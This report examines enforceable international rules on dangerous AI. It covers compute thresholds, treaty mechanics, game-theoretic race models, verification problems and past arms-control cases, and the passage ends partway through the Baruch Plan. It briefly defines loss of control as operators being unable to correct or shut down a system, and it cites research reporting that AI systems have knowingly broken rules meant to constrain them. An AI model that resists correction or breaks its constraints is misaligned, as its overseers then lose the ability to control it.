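# Enforceable international rules on dangerous AI: agreements built from below, regimes led by the great powers, and which could work

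## What makes an international rule on AI enforceable, and who can start one?

International rules on dangerous AI would be agreements between states to limit how anyone may build or use the most hazardous AI systems. Scientists, AI companies and governments have all proposed versions. As of December 2026, no treaty in force caps or bans the development of such systems, and the people who want one disagree about where to begin. Some would first build support among scientists, citizens, companies and smaller states, while others would start with the governments of the United States and China, the great powers of AI.

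Dangerous AI means AI that could cause mass harm through misuse or loss of human control, or help build systems that could. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists cyberattacks and the making of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as forms of misuse. Loss of control means that operators can no longer correct or switch off a system. Experts disagree about how likely or how near that is, though some think it could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

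Dangerous AI is different from frontier AI and superintelligence. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, so the systems that qualify change every few months. A narrow model built for biology could be dangerous without being at the frontier. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly all mental work, which no released system does.

National law addresses only part of the problem. Scholefield and colleagues report the usual reasons: harm from AI crosses borders, competing states may neglect safety, and checking compliance takes several governments because the supply chain for AI chips runs through many countries.

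### Compute as a measuring stick

Rule-makers need something they can measure, and most proposals use compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A rough estimate puts it at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single Nvidia H100, the industry's usual reference chip, would need about 40,000 years to complete that run at 40 percent of its peak speed. A hundred thousand H100s would need a little under five months, a very large building and more than a hundred megawatts of electricity. Compute is a practical basis for a treaty because it is physical, countable and hard to hide.

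A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. Treaty proposals would start regulating at points between 10²¹ and 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the starting point in every one of those treaty proposals.

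However, compute is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes less reliable over time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute, but its March 2025 version scores 137 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark tests, against 126 for the original GPT-4. A fixed threshold of 10²⁵ would have covered GPT-4 but not the more capable DeepSeek model. The number of models above any given threshold also rises quickly. Epoch AI found the first one above 10²⁶ in February 2025 and projected about thirty by the start of 2027. Drafters therefore provide for regular revision of the threshold. They also have to decide whether to count the compute that developers spend on a model after its main training run, which researchers disagree about.

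Testing models directly for dangerous abilities would target the harm more closely. But small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift the results substantially, and, as Scholefield and colleagues note, the British government's AI institute has warned that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. For now, compute works best as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

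### Treaties and soft law

A treaty is a written agreement that creates legal duties between states, and it becomes binding in steps. Negotiators agree on a text, which governments then sign. Signing declares an intention to join and obliges governments not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but it usually does not bind them to the treaty's terms until they ratify it, which means formally consenting to be bound. In many countries ratification requires a vote of the legislature, and an American president needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. The treaty enters into force when it meets a condition set in its text, commonly a certain number of ratifications, and then binds only the states that have ratified it. A badly chosen condition can keep a treaty from taking effect. The 1996 ban on nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states, and it has been out of force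 for thirty years because some of them have not ratified it.

States can also leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets the general rules for treaties, a party may withdraw on the terms that the text provides or with the consent of all the others. It may also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the change was unforeseen and radically transforms its remaining obligations under the treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that this plea could arise in an AI agreement if a state outside it gains a realistic chance of building more advanced systems than the members have.

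Soft law consists of declarations, pledges and standards that carry no legal duty. It is quicker to make because it needs no ratification. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, point out that informal norms can take hold while negotiations on binding rules stall. They also observe that American policy has been moving from treaties towards nonbinding agreements, so any near-term deal that includes the United States is more likely to be soft law.

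Whether a rule is legally binding is a separate question from whether anyone can enforce it. A ratified treaty without inspectors may change less than a voluntary standard that large customers insist on.

### Duty, detection, consequence

A rule is enforceable when it has a defined duty, a way to detect breaches, and a consequence that makes breach unattractive. For example, a group of states could agree that nobody may train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP without an outside safety audit, and that violators lose access to advanced chips. If the states instead promised only to "develop AI responsibly", inspectors could visit every data center in the world and still be unable to identify a violation. If the states kept the threshold but barred inspectors, a government could train a model above it in secret. If they allowed inspections but set no penalty, inspectors could report an unaudited training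 run and the developer could still finish the model.

AI makes each part harder. The duty rests on a proxy that needs constant revision. Detection, technically called verification (the methods by which parties check one another's compliance), has to be fast as well as accurate. Parties most fear a breakout, in which one of them secretly or openly returns to forbidden development. The response window is the time a state has to act after a rival's breakout before the rival's gain becomes decisive. If inspectors need a year to confirm a breach and the window is six months, even an accurate finding comes too late.

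No world police force enforces treaties. Finke distinguishes two situations. In the ordinary one, a violation might lead to sanctions or go to the United Nations Security Council, but great powers face only minor material penalties, so they are restrained mainly by the damage to their reputation. (The United States and China can also veto action by the Council.) In the more favorable one, the parties would hold keys to each other's AI hardware and could halt it by withholding them, but nobody has built such a system at that scale. Without one, a lasting agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it, given how the others would respond to a violation.

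### Two routes to an agreement

In the bottom-up route, actors other than the governments of the leading AI powers start an agreement and gather support for it before those powers consent. These actors may be scientists, the public, companies or middle powers, which are states that cannot win an AI race alone but hold markets, money or parts of the chip supply chain. They can try to persuade voters and experts inside the great powers to take up the cause. Middle powers can also use their assets as leverage over the great powers.

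In this report, "bottom-up" refers to who starts an agreement. Writers on climate policy often use the term differently, for an arrangement in which each state sets its own pledge, as under the Paris Agreement of 2015. Governments, including those of the largest emitters, negotiated that agreement in the usual way, so it is bottom-up only in how it sets its targets.

In the state-led route, the governments of the leading AI powers set the terms, through either negotiation or pressure. In a negotiated regime, the United States and China each accept limits in exchange for limits on the other. Their consent gives the limits a legal basis and can give inspectors access, but either side can refuse, so the terms can be no stricter than the more reluctant side will accept.

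An imposed regime does not need its target's signature. One power or bloc sets the terms and makes others comply by withholding chips, closing markets or threatening harsher measures. Maas and Villalobos describe a mild version, in which a state regulates at home and uses its power over the chip supply chain, or the size of its market, to change conduct abroad. But imposition leaves the strongest party unbound and gives the target a strong reason to hide violations. American export controls on chips, for example, slow Chinese developers but put no limit on American ones, and they have created a smuggling trade.

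Those who start an agreement need not be the ones who enforce it, though supporters of the two routes often confuse these roles. Ireland pressed the United Nations for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons from 1958, a decade before the United States and the Soviet Union settled the text and backed it. A campaign by scientists or small states could likewise lead to an AI treaty that Washington and Beijing enforce. Great powers can also start controls that depend on smaller states for enforcement. The United States began the controls on chipmaking equipment for China, but they work only because the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make much of that equipment, apply controls of their own. Even if smaller states could never punish a superpower for breaking an agreement, they might still be useful in starting one.

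### Who holds the power in 2026

According to the Epoch AI index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap has ranged from four months to 14. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the leading American developers, and Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also compete. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, but there are many others. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Under an agreement, Beijing would therefore have many more firms to supervise than Washington, and halting one of them would not halt the rest.

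Chinese AI models can score only slightly below American ones and still be months behind, because a small difference in score can take a long time to close. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 6 percent below Google's Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch AI's index, and it also scored below OpenAI's o3, released more than seven months earlier. Two estimates from 2026 can therefore both be right. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at a record low of 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*). In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described a lag of up to nine months.

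Rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, after American companies released new models. In ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), the China scholar Samm Sacks calls the gap "narrow and fragile". Most of this evidence fits a lag of about six to nine months. That estimate applies to public models, and each side's unreleased models are harder to compare.

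The gap in compute is far wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

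Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, which in theory could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in roughly six months. Huawei's less mature software would make the run take longer. Scarce computing power slows China's developers, but it does not keep them below any threshold that treaty drafters have considered.

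Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. A government that wanted to stop or inspect a training run in the United States could go to the few companies that own the chips.

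Chipmaking depends on even fewer firms, and several of the most important are outside both great powers. Nvidia designs its processors in California, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan using lithography machines, which print the circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML can supply the most advanced of these machines. The high-bandwidth memory beside each processor comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Export controls prevent SMIC, China's counterpart to TSMC, from buying the best lithography machines. Epoch AI expects this to hold SMIC at roughly the 5-nanometer class of chips until at least the end of the decade, while TSMC moves on to the 1.6- and 1.4-nanometer classes. Memory currently limits China's chip production more than lithography does. If Huawei had to rely only on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

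Smuggling and American policy could both change this picture. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in the country. The high end of that range is more than five times the low end, which shows how hard it is for outsiders to track smuggled chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Washington could thus sell off much of its leverage within a year, and it could not keep that leverage for long without the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.

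## Why do rival powers find it hard to agree on restraint?

The United States and China could both prefer that neither of them build dangerous AI, and still both build it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how that can happen.

### A game with two states

Suppose two states each decide whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back. If there is a catastrophe, both get 0. Otherwise, a state that leads alone gets 100, states that share the lead get 50 each, and a state that trails gets 10. Racing makes a catastrophe more likely because it leaves less time for safety work. A state's expected payoff is what it would get without a catastrophe, multiplied by the chance of avoiding one. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

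| | Both hold back | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk game: chance of catastrophe | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Low-risk game: payoffs | 47.5 each | 80 for the racer, 8 for the other | 30 each |
| High-risk game: chance of catastrophe | 5% | 60% | 70% |
| High-risk game: payoffs | 47.5 each | 40 for the racer, 4 for the other | 15 each |

In the low-risk game, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. A state that races gets 80 instead of 47.5 if its rival holds back, and 30 instead of 8 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 30, although each would get 47.5 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to hold back do not help, because each state gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

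In the high-risk game, racing alone yields only 40, less than mutual restraint, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. If it expects the rival to race, it will also race, since racing then yields 15 and holding back yields 4. This is a coordination game, in which either mutual restraint or mutual racing can last, depending on what each side expects. With these numbers, a state should hold back only if it thinks the rival is at least 60 percent likely to do the same.

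Fear of catastrophe can therefore lead rivals to hold back, but only if both sides share it. If Beijing believes the high-risk estimates and Washington believes the low-risk ones, Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing will expect this and race too, even though it puts the chance of catastrophe at 70 percent.

A smaller prize would weaken the incentive to race, just as a greater danger would. Even at the low-risk odds, racing alone is no longer worthwhile once sole leadership is worth less than about 59. So people who disagree about AI treaties may disagree about how much the winner would gain as well as how dangerous the race is.

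### Why a promise is not enough

A state cannot create trust just by giving its word, because keeping a promise may later stop being in its interest. Scholars of international relations call this the commitment problem. Suppose that two states in the high-risk game agree to hold back, and one then discovers a safety technique that cuts the risk of racing alone from 60 to 20 percent. Its payoff from racing alone doubles to 80, which is 32.5 more than it gets by keeping the promise. The other state can foresee this possibility when it signs, even if its partner is sincere.

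Shifts in power also make restraint hard to agree on. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state that arms successfully can demand better terms afterwards, so its rival may arm or attack early to prevent that. A deal can remove this motive if it rewards compliance and ends the reward when cheating is detected. But the threat to end the reward works only if the cheater still has something to lose. If one breakthrough in AI settled the contest for good, the injured party would have no later chance to retaliate.

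Rivals' hostile aims make cheating more tempting, so inspection has to meet a higher standard. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, goes further and argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States calls stable. But neither state in the game needs to value stability or like its rival, since each holds back when the alternative would leave it worse off. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that states have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones.

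### How inspection can threaten security

A government can prove that it is keeping to a limit by letting the other side inspect. Coe and Vaynman argue that governments rarely do this because inspectors learn about more than compliance. For example, a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons can also show an enemy how to attack the base.

In their model, one state could arm in secret while another watches it. In any period, a secret program succeeds with probability λ, and its success quickly becomes obvious. If it has not succeeded, monitors catch it with probability τ. The cheater loses the benefits of the deal with probability λ + τ(1 − λ), or 55 percent when λ is 10 percent and τ is 50 percent. More monitoring makes cheating less attractive, so a deal needs a minimum amount of it. But with too much monitoring, the watching state learns enough that it would rather attack, or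 build up its own forces, than keep the deal. No deal is possible if deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the watched state can safely allow.

Coe and Vaynman think this happened in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. To confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up weapons of mass destruction, inspectors needed access to the presidential palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programs. That office also protected Saddam, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors to protect the regime, and American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, which Iraq did not have.

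Governments have sometimes found ways to check compliance without exposing their military secrets. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They could not agree on limits for aircraft or armies, which would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized it could not accept such inspections itself. The treaty it eventually made with the Soviet Union allowed narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

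Earlier scholars blamed domestic politics for most failures of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements only because inspections strict enough to satisfy them are usually dangerous. The cases support this, but they come from only three settings, which is too few to show how often this danger was the decisive obstacle.

Limits on AI look hard to verify. Inspections have to be more intrusive when a capability is small, quick to build or similar to civilian technology, and one data center can serve hospitals, banks and an army. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the resulting dilemma for states, which want to curb military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, argue that monitors would need deep access to models, datasets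 and proprietary code, and that governments and companies are very unlikely to grant it.

That objection is strong against a treaty that tries to certify how models behave, but weaker against a limit on compute, since inspectors could count chips and check how long they run without reading the code. A compute limit would need a device like the missile sensor. Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a neutral monitor that reports only whether a state is complying, but each side would have to believe that the other's spies had not infiltrated it. The CIA reportedly infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq. Coe and Vaynman expect deals to be easier between open societies, but that does not help with China.

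More encouragingly, they also find that if monitoring were perfect and revealed no other information, a deal would be possible even where cheating was very tempting and the response to it slow. The watching state would see the violation at once and be no worse off than if it had never made the deal. In an AI pause, however, the watching state would also have stopped its own work and would have to make up the lost time, so it would need to be able to restart quickly as well as detect violations early.

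### When it helps to know how close the rival is

Inspection can also reveal how far ahead or behind each side is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models whether this knowledge makes a race safer. In the model, two states each decide how much performance to give up for safety. The winner deploys the technology, and a disaster that harms both states is more likely if the winner invested less in safety.

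The result depends on how decisive a small lead is. A state half a unit ahead in performance wins 62 percent of the time when the model's measure of decisiveness is 1, and 99 percent when it is 10. Greater decisiveness makes most races more dangerous because cutting corners on safety improves a state's chance of winning more.

Knowing a rival's capability can lower risk, because states that find they are far apart compete less, or raise it, because states that find they are close cut back on safety to win. Openness is therefore safer than secrecy in most races, but more dangerous in highly decisive races between bitter rivals. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins and losing to the rival is almost as bad as disaster (an enmity of 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1), a leader whose capability is 0.45 units above its rival's would accept a 50 percent chance of disaster. With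 a lead of only 0.09 units, it would accept a 90 percent chance.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles but hid how many they had, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000. The space race showed the danger of openness. The public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 led Washington to speed up a satellite program it had treated as a low priority. These examples show how the model works but do not test it.

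Public models already show that China is only months behind the United States. Inspectors could also reveal details about unreleased systems. If the two countries' unreleased systems were nearly equal, and a small lead in AI were decisive, publishing those details could make the race worse. Monitors would do better to report whether each side is within the agreed limit and keep the rest confidential.

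### Agreements that enforce themselves

Any AI agreement between great powers would lack an outside enforcer, as environmental treaties do. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found that such treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource.

According to *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998), a treaty can enforce itself only if no country gains by staying out and no member gains by ignoring its duties. The threat of punishment must also be credible, which means that the other members must prefer, individually and as a group, to carry it out rather than overlook the breach or negotiate something milder.

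Whether an agreement holds can depend on how many countries join. Suppose a country that restrains itself loses 10 units and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 4. If three countries take part, each receives 12 and comes out 2 ahead. If one left, the other two would each receive only 8 and lose 10, so they would stop too. All three can see that leaving would end the agreement, so they stay. With four members, each comes out 6 ahead. But if one leaves, the other three still come out 2 ahead, so their threat to abandon the treaty is not credible. The country that leaves receives 12 without restraining itself, which is more than the 6 it gained as a member.

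Barrett concludes that nearly all countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains are small. Karp and Simon (2012) dispute this, showing that under more general assumptions a stable group can be large even when the gains are large. The disagreement matters less for AI, where an agreement might begin with only two indispensable members. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* finds that cooperation among a few countries can bring significant gains, though success is by no means certain.

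In other ways, restraint is harder to agree on in AI than in climate policy. A country that ignores a climate treaty saves some money, whereas one that races alone in AI might hope to dominate the others. Barrett also finds that a treaty that can deter members from leaving can easily deter them from cheating, because leaving is the worst thing a member can do. But in AI, cheating secretly could be worse than leaving openly, because it gives the others no warning.

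Fear of catastrophe can help enforce an agreement. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when the benefit of avoiding a dangerous climate threshold is large enough, each country will do its part as long as the others do. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) supports this with experiments in which fear of a known threshold made cooperation almost certain, even when players did not know how much damage crossing it would do.

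Uncertainty about where the danger threshold lies can make restraint harder to coordinate. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews experiments in which players paid from their own funds to prevent a shared loss. Players coordinated well when they knew the threshold. Coordination collapsed when they did not, although they still cooperated more than players who faced no threshold.

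AI fits the unfavorable case, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before people lose control of it. A compute threshold gives states a definite limit, but negotiators choose where to set it. A government that doubts the danger begins at that limit has less reason to stay below it.

### Would it be better to win the race, or to steer it?

McBride and Thierer want the United States to stay ahead in AI and sign nothing binding. They argue that rival governments have little hope of agreeing on what a safe or "aligned" AI is, because even people within one country disagree. But a treaty can ban training above a set amount of compute without defining good values. They also expect authoritarian states to cheat. Governments do break agreements when they benefit from it, which is why the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty relied on inspections instead of trust.

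McBride and Thierer, who in January 2025 regarded fears about AI-assisted weapons as overblown, worry mainly that the United States would lose its lead if it accepted restraint. That would be a serious loss if the dangers are as small as they believe. If the risk is high, however, leading alone is worth less than mutual restraint, so the dispute is about the size of the risk. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI systems have since knowingly broken rules meant to constrain them. This makes a very low estimate of the risk harder to defend, though it falls well short of proving a 60 percent chance of catastrophe.

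A more cautious argument for racing is that a lead gives the leader time for safety work. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, rivals that know they are far apart compete less, which gives the argument some support. But the same paper cites earlier work in which a wider gap increases the risk between bitter enemies. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan assumes China would not attack before America won, and that America would use its lead for safety work.

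Skeptics have better evidence from history. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They also expect national safety standards to weaken when countries can gain by cutting corners. Both points are good reasons to think an AI agreement is unlikely, but they do not show that one is impossible. The three researchers think it is too soon to tell which kind of international regime is most feasible.

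Rendall and colleagues oppose a race but also doubt that restrictions would last. They warn that a race could end in defeat, war or the loss of human control over AI. They see little sign that China is racing towards superintelligence and fear that American talk of a race could provoke one. In the high-risk game, that talk would do harm by lowering each side's confidence that the other will hold back. Yet they expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make a limit on large data centers ineffective. They suggest that steering AI towards forms that favor defenders and sharing safety research may be more feasible.

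Their point about hardware counts more against a permanent ban than a temporary one, which could still allow years of safety work. Steering is also uncertain, since they acknowledge that researchers do not yet know whether or how it could favor defenders. Sharing safety research is easier to start, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, and one country can do it alone. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

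But safer technology can also make racing more attractive. If shared research turned the high-risk game into the low-risk one, payoffs for two states already racing would rise from 15 to 30. Two states that had been holding back would each be tempted to race, and if both did, their payoffs would fall from 47.5 to 30.

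## What do earlier treaties show about who has to start?

Six past attempts by governments to ban dangerous things are relevant to AI. Judging by them, almost anyone can start a treaty. Irish diplomats, atmospheric chemists and charities that fitted artificial limbs have all done it. Getting the great powers to change their conduct is harder, and has nearly always required their consent. In these cases the great powers are the United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia) and, over time, China.

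| Case | Who began it | Great powers | Checks | Cost of a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States | Soviet Union refused | International ownership and inspection | Punishment with no veto | Never adopted |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Ireland, then both superpowers | All joined, China in 1992 | Inspectors | Referral to the Security Council | About 190 parties; nine nuclear-armed states |
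| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Britain, then both superpowers | All joined, China in 1984 | None | Complaint to the Security Council | Nearly 190 parties; large secret Soviet program |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Scientists, a UN agency, the United States and smaller states | All joined, China in 1991 | Reported data, air sampling | Loss of aid and trade | 198 parties; about 99% of the chemicals phased out |
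| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Campaigners and middle powers | All outside | Self-reporting, campaigners' research | Criticism | 162 parties; over 55 million mines destroyed |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Campaigners and non-nuclear states | All outside | Existing nuclear inspections | Criticism | 75 parties by July 2026; none nuclear-armed |

People remember these six cases because they went unusually well or badly, so they cannot show how often either route succeeds. They are more useful for understanding why each attempt succeeded or failed.

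### Landmines: a ban without the great powers

An antipersonnel mine can explode under someone's foot decades after a war has ended. In 1992 six charities and human rights groups formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The usual forum for disarmament talks works by consensus, so any great power could have blocked a ban there. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed that forum by inviting governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 and sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated.

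Delegates finished the text in Oslo that September. The United States, the strongest military power, asked for exceptions, including one for Korea. The others refused, which kept the ban strict but lost American support. In 1997, 122 countries signed, while the United States, Russia and China stayed out (Delval and Rogers, 2026, *Legality and Reality*).

Members may not use, make or transfer the mines. They have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear their land. The treaty has no permanent inspectors. Governments report on themselves, and the campaign checks their claims in a yearly study. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), 94 members have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Greece was supposed to finish by March 2008 but still had mines in 2025, and the only penalty has been bad publicity. Landmine Monitor describes holding governments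 to their promises as a job for non-governmental organizations, which cannot fine them.

Recorded casualties from mines and unexploded ordnance fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to roughly 3,500 in 2013. By 2025 they had risen to 6,929, a five-year high, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which belongs to the treaty.

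The treaty has also lost members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland joined between 2003 and 2012, when an invasion seemed remote, even though neighboring Russia kept its own mines. In March 2025 the defense ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving, warning that threats from Russia and Belarus had grown significantly (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). All five countries gave the required six months' notice. Poland was the last to leave, on 20 February 2026 (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit, 2026, *Convention President on Announcement of Potential Production and Deployment of Anti-Personnel Mines*).

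Ukraine could not legally leave the Mine Ban Treaty, because a member cannot withdraw during an armed conflict. In July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend" the treaty instead. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the other members rejected this because the treaty has no provision for suspension. There are signs that Ukraine has used the mines anyway.

After three countries joined and five left, 162 still belong. Most of them face no invasion, so their membership is weak evidence of how they would behave if they faced one.

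### A nuclear ban without nuclear states

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was made the same way, but against a far more valuable weapon. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* traces it to the Humanitarian Initiative, a group of non-nuclear states that wanted disarmament talks to start from what a nuclear war would do to people. When a 2015 conference on the older Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to bring the progress they had hoped for, they wrote their own treaty. In July 2017, 122 states voted for it, and it took effect in January 2021.

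Joining the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) means giving up nuclear weapons and any reliance on an ally's. By November 2026, 101 states had joined or signed, more than half the world's total, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has done either, and all nine are spending heavily to modernize or enlarge their arsenals. Another 33 states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons have also stayed out, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and nearly all of NATO.

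The treaty includes a procedure for nuclear powers that decide to disarm, but none has used it. The text, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints, gives such a state 60 days to submit a plan for the "verified and irreversible" elimination of its program. The state must then negotiate the details with an international authority that the members designate.

The nuclear ban treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that members condemned "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence". Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they also agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. Members can help victims on their own, but they cannot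 remove other countries' warheads.

Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty ask for patience. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor reports that it has lately gained members about as fast as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention did at the same age, although its total is still lower. Those treaties also took years to acquire authority, but Washington and Moscow sponsored both from the beginning. More ratifications by states without nuclear weapons do not bring the nine nuclear-armed states any closer to joining the ban.

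### Can a ban change states that never join?

Campaigners also reply that a treaty can influence countries that have not joined it through stigma. Once most countries regard a weapon as illegitimate, a government that uses it loses support at home and among its allies, and companies that make it may lose investors.

American conduct on landmines supports this argument. The United States never joined the ban, yet Abramson notes that for decades it made no new antipersonnel mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid more than any other country to clear them. The decline in production also supports the argument. More than 50 countries once made these mines. Landmine Monitor now lists 12 that make them or have not ruled out doing so, and only four of those appear to be actively producing them.

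The United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, which weakens the case that the treaty itself changed American policy. The campaign began that same year, so public disapproval may partly explain the decision, but so may the judgment that the mines were of little use to an army that expected to keep moving.

The United States also abandoned its restraint when the mines became useful again. President Biden sent some to Ukraine in late 2024. A year later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that lets commanders deploy them anywhere in the world. Russia has laid mines throughout the war in Ukraine, and Myanmar's army has increased its use of them. Neither government depends much on voters or on the good opinion of the countries that support the ban.

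There is less evidence that the ban on nuclear weapons has had an effect. By about 2022, roughly a hundred financial institutions had policies against investing in companies that make them, but all nine nuclear-armed states have kept funding their arsenals. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the ban cannot explain this, because more than 70 of those years passed before it appeared.

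So stigma appears to work on states that care about their reputation and do not badly need the weapon. It is harder to apply to AI in one way, because a training run has no victims to photograph, even if the system it produces later turns out to be disastrous. The landmine campaign could show the public people who had lost their legs, and in January 1997 Princess Diana walked through a minefield in Angola in front of television cameras. Stigma is easier to apply to AI in another way, because frontier developers compete for a small pool of researchers and sell to the public all over the world, so disapproval could reach them through their staff and customers. That might restrain a company, but it would do less to restrain a government that thought AI would decide the balance of power, given that five democracies dropped the landmine ban for the sake of a much less important weapon.

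### The Baruch Plan: starting at the top and failing

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs when its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan for controlling them to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The plan grew out of a report by a committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Their advisers had concluded that inspection would not be enough, because the same mines and factories could supply both power stations and bombs. They wanted an international authority to own or manage the dangerous facilities in every country, so that if a government seized them, other countries would know at once and have about a year to respond before it could build weapons (a long "response window", in the terms used for AI).

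Baruch added that no state should be able to veto its own punishment. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs last, once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order: all states would first ban and destroy the bombs, then discuss controls.

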